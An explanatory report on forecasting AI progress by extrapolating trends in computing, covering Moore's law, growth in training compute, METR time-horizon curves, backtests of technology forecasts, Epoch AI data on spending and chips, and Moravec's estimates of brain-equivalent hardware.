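# Forecasting the pace of AI progress from trends in computing and knowledge

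## How a growth curve becomes a forecast about AI

Trend-based forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) take a quantity that people have measured for many years, such as computer speed, and extend its curve to predict when machines will match human abilities. The data are often good, and computer hardware has improved so regularly that its trend is easy to extend as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. But extending that line only predicts how fast computers will be, and predicting their intelligence from their speed requires further assumptions that are not in the data.

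Forecasts of this kind go back to the 1960s, and nine cases illustrate their history. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, was the template, and researchers now track the computing used to build AI models in the same way. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the hardware curve to predict when computers would match estimates of the brain's capacity. A 1960 equation for world population, in which the population reached infinity at a finite date, became a model of runaway growth. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a machine with transformative abilities. Later forecasters have extended the curve of AI ability itself, or modelled AI systems that speed up AI research. The last two cases, one on medicine and the other on law and software development, concern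 how fast people adopt AI once it exists.

### What the forecasts count

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model, so it depends on both how fast the machines are and how long they run. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, for instance FLOP/s per dollar.

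Training compute and price-performance grow at different rates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. If price-performance doubles every two years, it rises only 1.4-fold a year, and bigger budgets and longer training runs must account for the rest. Anyone who extends the training-compute curve is therefore assuming that spending will keep growing and chips will keep improving.

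The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Forecasters define it differently. Sarma and colleagues mean a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, while some of the forecasters they review require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The wording of the target can affect a forecast more than the data does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines.

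### The chain of inference

In each of these forecasts, the forecaster measures a trend, assumes that it will continue, and converts the extended trend into a level of AI capability. Some forecasters then estimate from that capability how much AI will be used in real work.

Measurement is the most reliable part of such a forecast, but it is less reliable than the charts suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely cited curve of "time horizons", the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR treats the human times as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum author, added the missing uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large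 as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tests also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, near the 90% or so that human experts reach. A curve of those scores flattens because the exam leaves little room for higher scores, whether or not the models are still improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR staff, reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

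Extending a growth curve assumes that the causes of the growth will persist. Moore's law lasted partly because chip makers planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". When the causes change, growth can speed up as well as slow down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on the company's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who had extended the old rate would have expected about half the gain that followed. The estimate deserves some caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic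 redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Most of the guesswork lies in converting growth in computing into growth in capability. Better AI on the current path requires more computing, but no law determines how much better AI gets with a given increase. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that exponential growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Measuring capability directly does not remove the problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from METR's finding that time horizons doubled every seven months, turns this into AI systems "over three times more capable each year", and arrives at AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is sound, but it treats task length as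 a measure of overall capability. METR measured the length of certain tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems could complete, and no one has defined a sense in which completing tasks 5,000 times longer makes a system 5,000 times more capable.

The choice of tasks also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes METR's newer tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, even as the models' scores on tasks with checkable answers kept rising.

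Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity lagged its first adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, though signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory. Because these stages can be years apart, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

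Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on real work lags behind the benchmark trend even inside the companies that build the models. On his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but unlike the benchmarks, they come from actual work.

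### Three curves that start alike

Forecasters mostly choose among three shapes of growth.

- Exponential growth has a constant doubling time d: x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d), where x₀ is the starting value.
- Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity grows: x(t) = C / (T − t). The formula reaches infinity at the finite time T, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.
- Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K: x(t) = K / (1 + A · e^(−st)), where s sets the early growth rate and A the starting value. Growth turns from speeding up to slowing down when x reaches half of K.

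Suppose someone measures a quantity for three years, and it rises from 1 to about 1.33. The exponential 1.1^t, the hyperbola 12 / (12 − t) and the logistic curve 3 / (1 + 2e^(−0.157t)) all fit these readings.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
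| 9 | 2.36 | 4.00 | 2.02 |
| 11 | 2.85 | 12.00 | 2.21 |
| 12 | 3.14 | infinite | 2.30 |
| 20 | 6.73 | no meaning | 2.76 |

Up to year 3, the curves differ by less than 2%, which is smaller than the error in many measurements. By year 11, the hyperbola is more than four times as high as the exponential, and a year later it reaches infinity. With a longer run of data, the hyperbola would be recognizable fairly soon, because its growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles. The logistic curve is harder to rule out because its ceiling could be anywhere above the latest measurement.

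The equation behind the three curves suggests that the exponential is a special case rather than a neutral choice between the other two. If a quantity x grows at the rate dx/dt = k · x^p, its growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1. Growth is hyperbolic if p is larger, with x reaching infinity in finite time, while a smaller p makes the percentage growth rate keep falling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge solution" for this reason. The equation alone is no reason to expect a real singularity, and *From AGI to ASI* calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, given the frictions and limits of finite systems.

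Researchers disagree about whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes the time horizons of leading AI models. METR fitted an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the same results for 15 models released up to November 2025. The curve's turning point is 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the logistic curve because the two fits used different scales. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every doubling equal weight, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, so the few longest ones dominate the error. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

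They explain the long exponential run by treating AI capability as a product of separate technologies, each of which follows a logistic curve. They prove that such a product keeps climbing steeply as long as new technologies arrive, then levels off after the last one matures. On this account, basic language-model ability reached its turning point in November 2024, and training models to reason step by step, which arrived that autumn, sustained growth until its own expected turning point in June 2026. No plateau had appeared by November 2026, when METR still found exponential improvement in some capabilities, according to Newsroom America. But five months past a turning point is too short to test the model, which is also hard to refute because a new technology could have arrived in the meantime and kept growth going.

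### From a rate to a date

A doubling time of d days corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(365/d). A factor of 1,000 takes almost exactly ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Days | Yearly factor | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 730 | 1.41 | 19.9 |
| 18 months | 548 | 1.59 | 15.0 |
| 1 year | 365 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 7 months | 213 | 3.28 | 5.8 |
| 4 months | 122 | 7.95 | 3.3 |

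Forecasting a rate ("training compute will grow fourfold a year") requires only the trend, and a year or two of data can confirm or refute the forecast. Forecasting a date also requires today's level and a threshold that counts as success. The waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(threshold / today's level), and errors in the three inputs affect it differently.

A threshold one million times today's level is about 20 doublings away. If the quantity doubles every two years, it will get there in 40 years, but if it doubles every 18 months, it will take only 30. A six-month disagreement about the doubling time therefore moves the date by a decade. Sarma and colleagues give a range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth for training compute, which puts the same threshold 7.7 to 10 years away.

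An error in the level or the threshold shifts the forecast by a fixed number of doublings, however distant the date. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found in METR's horizons amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at a seven-month doubling time. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 6.6 years if the doubling time is two years, but by only 1.7 years if growth is fourfold a year. A poor guess about the threshold therefore matters less when the trend is fast, provided that the trend holds.

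A backtest can check a forecasting method before the forecast date arrives, by applying the method to old data and comparing its forecasts with what followed. A researcher might fit a curve to chip data up to 2010 without looking at later years, extend it to 2020 and record the error, then repeat this from other starting years. This is a harder test than a close fit to data the researcher has already seen. Ge and colleagues claim only a close fit of that kind for their curves.

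The most successful early forecast was about chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Chess ratings measure ability directly, on a scale that covers both people and machines, so Russell and Norvig did not have to convert a trend in computing into a forecast of ability. AGI has no such scale, and since it has not arrived, no one can backtest the conversion from computing to AGI. The record of informal guesses is poor. One analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed forecasts.

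### How forecasters classify the methods

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the older division of forecasting methods into statistical techniques, of which trend extrapolation is the most common, and judgmental techniques such as surveys. Sarma and colleagues divide the methods into four classes. Expert surveys draw on people who know the field, but their answers change with the wording of the question, and experts have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. Crowd forecasts and prediction markets respond faster to news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026, though the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Compute-centric models project when available computing will reach some anchor, often an estimate of the brain's capacity, and such estimates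 vary by orders of magnitude. Empirical trend extrapolation stays closest to observed data but cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

The review also grades the robustness of the signals that these methods use, rating trends in compute as high, the continued link between compute and model performance as medium, and predictions of specific dates as low. Confidence drops as a forecast moves from the measured curve toward AGI. The grades reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, and Sarma and colleagues do not offer them as a measure of how accurate forecast dates are. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the human authors then checked and revised.

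## Moore's law and the growth of AI computing

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast how many components would fit on a chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he first drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 in an internal paper. The number of components per chip had doubled every year. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extended the line to 1975. About 60 components fitted on a chip in 1965, at least in the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). Ten doublings would raise that number to about 61,000, close to Moore's figure of 65,000 for 1975.

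Moore counted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, not the most that could fit. A chip with few components spreads the cost of making and packaging it over too few of them, while a crowded chip is more likely to contain a fault that ruins it. The cheapest number lies in between, and Moore plotted how it grew. His forecast was therefore partly an economic claim about which chips would be worth making. In the passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)*, he called the longer-term rate of growth "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change for at least ten years.

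In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, lengthened the doubling time to two years, the figure used in today's Moore's law. This was a large revision, since at the slower rate the count grows only 32-fold in a decade.

### How the forecast became a target

According to the Computer History Museum, Moore first used the forecast to interest customers in designing systems around more complex Fairchild chips, and it later became a guiding principle for the whole industry. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software, and no supplier wants to pay for its part years before the others finish theirs. A doubling time that everyone expects gives suppliers a common date. Experts from chip makers' associations in the United States, Europe and Asia eventually wrote these dates into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which looked up to 15 years ahead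 and set out what each part of the manufacturing process would need.

The record of Moore's law is weaker evidence for extrapolation in general because the forecast helped to cause its own success. It gave the industry a shared schedule, which most technologies don't have. The smooth curve also doesn't show what was needed to sustain it, including a research effort that kept growing.

### Testing trends on old data

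Chips are also an unfair test of extrapolation because people remember them for keeping to their trend. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor data from 1970 to 2014 and forecast transistor counts for 2014 to 2018. Every later count fell within the predicted range. But four years is only about two doublings, and the test used the technology that Moore's law was made to describe.

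A better test takes many technologies and many starting dates. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and used them to backtest six proposed laws of progress. The two best-known laws were these:

- Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time: cost = A · e^(−mt).
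- Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, makes cost fall with cumulative production x, the total number of units ever made: cost = B · x^(−w).

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. In a summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Nagy and colleagues also report that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, typically by 2.5% a year. The error itself therefore grew faster at longer horizons.

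Wright's law and Moore's law perform almost equally well because, if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w · g. Cost data alone cannot then distinguish them. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Both laws then give a fall of about 10.6% a year. If production slows so that the doubling takes four years, Wright's law gives only 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still gives 10.6%. The difference matters for AI chips because a slump in sales would slow the fall in cost only under Wright's law. Past data offer little help in choosing between the laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later backtest, found that Wright's law performed only slightly better and that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by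 a similar amount.

### How forecast error widens

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats each deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so shocks have a permanent effect, and the forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from a fitted line.

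They estimated the drift from only six consecutive years of prices, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this from every possible starting year for 53 technologies, which gave 6,391 forecasts. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K.

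Real errors were larger than this. Their average square was about twice what the formula gave, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a parameter θ, which replaces (τ + τ²/m) with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

The value of θ was set at 0.63 to match the observed errors, so the match is not independent confirmation. Still, this one value worked at almost every horizon from 1 to 20 years, which is reassuring.

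For transistor prices, for example, Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data, or 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. The central forecast for ten years ahead is a change of −5.0 in the logarithm of the price, or a 148-fold fall. The bracket is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, and the fraction is 36/34 = 1.06. Multiplying the bracket, the fraction and K² together and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.88, which the correction for θ raises to 1.18. Since e^1.18 is about 3.3, the price should be within a factor of 3.3 of the forecast roughly two times in three, a fall of between 45-fold and 480-fold.

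An error of 1.18 on the logarithmic scale equals only 2.4 years of progress, because the price falls by 0.50 on that scale every year. The same error would equal more years for a technology whose price falls more slowly.

| Technology | Drift | K | Central forecast, 10 years | Typical error in price | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold fall | factor of 3.3 | 2.4 |
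| DRAM memory | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold fall | factor of 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold fall | factor of 2.1 | 7.5 |

Forecasts for solar modules have the smallest error in price but by far the largest error in timing. Computing hardware is an unusually good basis for forecasting dates because its trend is steep compared with its noise.

Two features of the test make the method look better than it is, though. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through the period those records cover could not have known which ones to drop, so the formula understates the risk that progress stops. They also tested only unit costs, but training compute also depends on how many units someone decides to buy, which neither backtest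 covers.

### Training compute has outrun Moore's law

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that the training compute of leading AI models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every six months, compute would have grown about 270 million-fold over those 14 years. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a 128-fold increase over the same period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

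Better chips account for a small part of the growth in AI training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute of the largest training run from the cost of the hardware, its price-performance and the length of the run. Its central estimate is growth of 4.6-fold a year, with spending contributing about threefold. The contribution of price-performance can be calculated from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study of more than 500 systems built since 2019. The performance of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.32 times as much computing each year. Longer runs account for the remaining growth.

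| Part of the growth | Yearly factor | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 3.0 | 1.58 |
| Price-performance | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| Longer training runs (remainder) | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| Training compute | 4.6 | 2.20 |

On these figures, spending accounts for more than 70% of the doublings. The split between spending and run length is less certain than the table suggests, because the cost of the leading supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year, not threefold. If spending on training runs had grown only that fast, longer runs and fuller use of the chips would have had to increase training compute about 1.8-fold a year. Price-performance contributes 0.40 doublings a year either way, and it is the only part of the growth that could continue on a fixed budget. If spending and run length stopped growing, training compute would double about every two and a half years, slower than Moore's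 law.

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. If run length grew by 16% a year from 100 days, runs would last a full year within a decade, and their chips would be out of date by the time they finished. Spending can grow further, but it also has a limit. Epoch AI's central projection reaches a $200 billion cluster in 2030. If the cost kept tripling each year, a cluster would cost $1.8 trillion in 2032 and $16 trillion in 2034, roughly half of current annual US GDP.

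Epoch AI assumes that growth in spending drops to 20% a year after 2030, as power and chips run short. If price-performance improves 1.32-fold a year and training runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year, doubling every 18 months. It would then grow tenfold from 2030 to 2035, compared with about 2,000-fold at the old rate.

Epoch AI's spending forecast for 2030 is partly a judgment. It lowered its central and high scenarios after finding that they would require an unreasonable amount of electricity, and it checked the result against the opinions of 13 of its staff. The scenarios range from a $30 billion cluster, if AI disappoints investors, to a $1 trillion one. The largest is about 33 times the smallest, a gap equal to 2.3 years of growth at the current rate.

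### Money, power and chips in late 2026

Spending on AI computing has so far kept growing. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, includes an estimate from 18 November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

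Revenue has grown at a similar pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. The planned data centres still cost far more than the companies' profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for the next round of construction, but it depends on investors expecting revenue to keep multiplying, and very few companies of this size have even doubled their revenue in a year.

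The supply of chips is growing more slowly than these budgets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from an estimated rate of roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

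The largest developers have increased their share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Others still hold most of that stock, so the largest developers can keep gaining share for some time. At those rates, a company that started with a tenth of the total would own all of it after eight years.

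Electricity is the other physical limit. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In 2025, Epoch AI projected from its supercomputer data that the largest system of 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts, about eight times its estimate of the capacity of the site that Anthropic and Amazon share at New Carlisle, Indiana. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, and spending more speeds up construction only up to a point.

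Memory matters most during inference, when companies run models for their users. To produce each word or fragment of a word, a chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. That record grows with the length of the task, so an AI agent that works for hours can fill the memory while much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage of computing power soon if trends continue, especially for long tasks. Prices for the best models would then rise, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. A shortage would also affect training, because companies would have to divide scarce chips between serving customers and building the next model.

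### Different measures, different trends

Because memory limits inference, FLOP/s alone doesn't capture much of what newer chips can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while the chips' raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold over the same period. The difference comes from improvements in memory and communication. The 4.6 figure matches the growth rate of training compute only by coincidence.

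Computing power can grow faster than the number of chips. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful. The record power capacity for a single data centre has doubled every ten months, but Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity has doubled every seven, since each watt now supports more computation.

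A trend can also slow in one measure and continue in another. For about half a century, the number of computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years. In 2016, Jonathan Koomey, who had identified the trend, and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Transistors were still shrinking, but from around 2005 shrinking them no longer kept power density constant. Extending the old efficiency trend for ten years from 2000 would have predicted an 83-fold gain, while the new rate gives about 14-fold.

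The table compares Moore's law with rates from Epoch AI's data. The last column shows what each rate would produce over a decade, though the fastest are very unlikely to last that long.

| What is measured | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Ten-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.32 | 30 months | 16 |
| Components per chip (Moore, 1975) | forecast | 1.41 | 24 months | 32 |
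| Performance per chip in those supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 18 months | 110 |
| Record power capacity of one data centre | since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 10 months | 4,100 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 9,500 |
| Record computing capacity of one data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months | 140,000 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | one year to late 2026 | 4.6 | 5 months | 4 million |
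| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5 | 5 months | 10 million |

The slow rates at the top of the table describe the technology alone, while most of the faster ones also include growing budgets. A forecaster predicting when a $1,000 computer will reach a given speed needs the trend in price-performance and can ignore the boom in data centres. Predicting the largest model that a company will train in 2030 requires the rate in the bottom row and an estimate of how much investors will pay.

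## Moravec's forecast: computers as fast as the brain by the 2020s

To forecast AI progress from the trend in price-performance, a forecaster has to decide how fast a computer must be. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his answer on the human brain. Moravec (1998) recalls in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that he came to the problem through robot vision. His computer in the 1970s needed seconds to process every point of a camera image once and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec then worked, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and lacked only the right programs. Moravec argued that they were about a million times too slow.

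### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot-vision programs do similar work. He measured computing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image.
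2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a whole image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which a computer could match at 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The first three steps compare a piece of nerve tissue with a program that does roughly the same job. The fourth assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. The ratio of sizes is also rough, because Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which implies only that the brain is at least 30,000 times larger.

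In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange with readers, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a thin, specialised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. His rough count of the signals between columns of cortical cells gave 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume gives a lower estimate than Moravec's, since the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Moravec preferred volume because two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour more computing per unit of volume. He accepted that the retina might not be typical, and that his estimate could be too high or too low.

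Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched a 3-million-MIPS computer. That is about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close contest as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and an estimate ten times higher would have fit equally well if Kasparov applied only one three-hundredth.

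### Waiting for a $1,000 brain

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because a $20 million machine that did one person's work would be a waste when physicists needed it for simulations. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

Personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). By Moravec's estimate, they had to become a million times faster to match the brain, which takes 20 doublings. Computing power at a given price had doubled every two years until the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Starting from 1997, 20 doublings at those rates would finish in 2037, 2027 and 2017. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

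The mathematician I. J. Good was more optimistic, predicting in 1970 that machines would reach human-level intelligence in 1993, give or take ten years. By Moravec's estimate, a personal computer in 1993 had about one ten-millionth of the speed needed.

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, thought the $1,000 threshold was far too strict. A $1,000 computer as fast as the brain, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour, and its work would be worth at least several hundred times that. She expected someone to build such a machine once it cost about $1 million, which brings Moravec's date forward by a little over a decade.

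### How much the brain estimate matters

Other estimates of the brain's speed differ from Moravec's by much more than a factor of ten. To compare them, Grace used an empirical relation between MIPS and FLOP/s to convert his 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Ray Kurzweil, who based his own dates on a similar calculation, used 10^16 operations per second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and judged 10^15 more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25, depending on the level of biological detail. Their figures are higher partly because they were estimating the computing needed to copy a brain's workings, while Moravec wanted only to match its performance.

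A tenfold disagreement amounts to 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years if computing power doubles every year, as it did when Moravec was writing. Grace estimated in 2015 that computing prices fell tenfold about every four years. If price-performance improves 1.32-fold a year, the rate for leading AI supercomputers since 2019, a tenfold improvement takes 8.3 years. The table shows how much later than Moravec's date each estimate would put brain-speed hardware at the same price.

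| Estimate | FLOP/s | Delay if prices fall tenfold every 4 years | Delay at 1.32-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 2 years earlier | 4 years earlier |
| Moravec, converted | 3 × 10^13 | none | none |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 6 years | 13 years |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 10 years | 21 years |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 14 years | 29 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, least detail | 10^18 | 18 years | 38 years |
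| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detail | 10^25 | 46 years | 96 years |

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is more than 300 times Moravec's, but at the faster rate of growth in computing, it delays the forecast date by only a decade. Forecasters could therefore disagree about the brain and still roughly agree on the date. At the slower rate, the same difference delays the date by two decades.

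### What Moravec predicted in 1988

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the 10 trillion operations per second needed to match the brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The section's heading puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. Some writers say that Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, but the book gives that date for hardware. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), for example, opens with an invented dialogue in which Moravec presents human-level AI by 2010 as the book's prediction.

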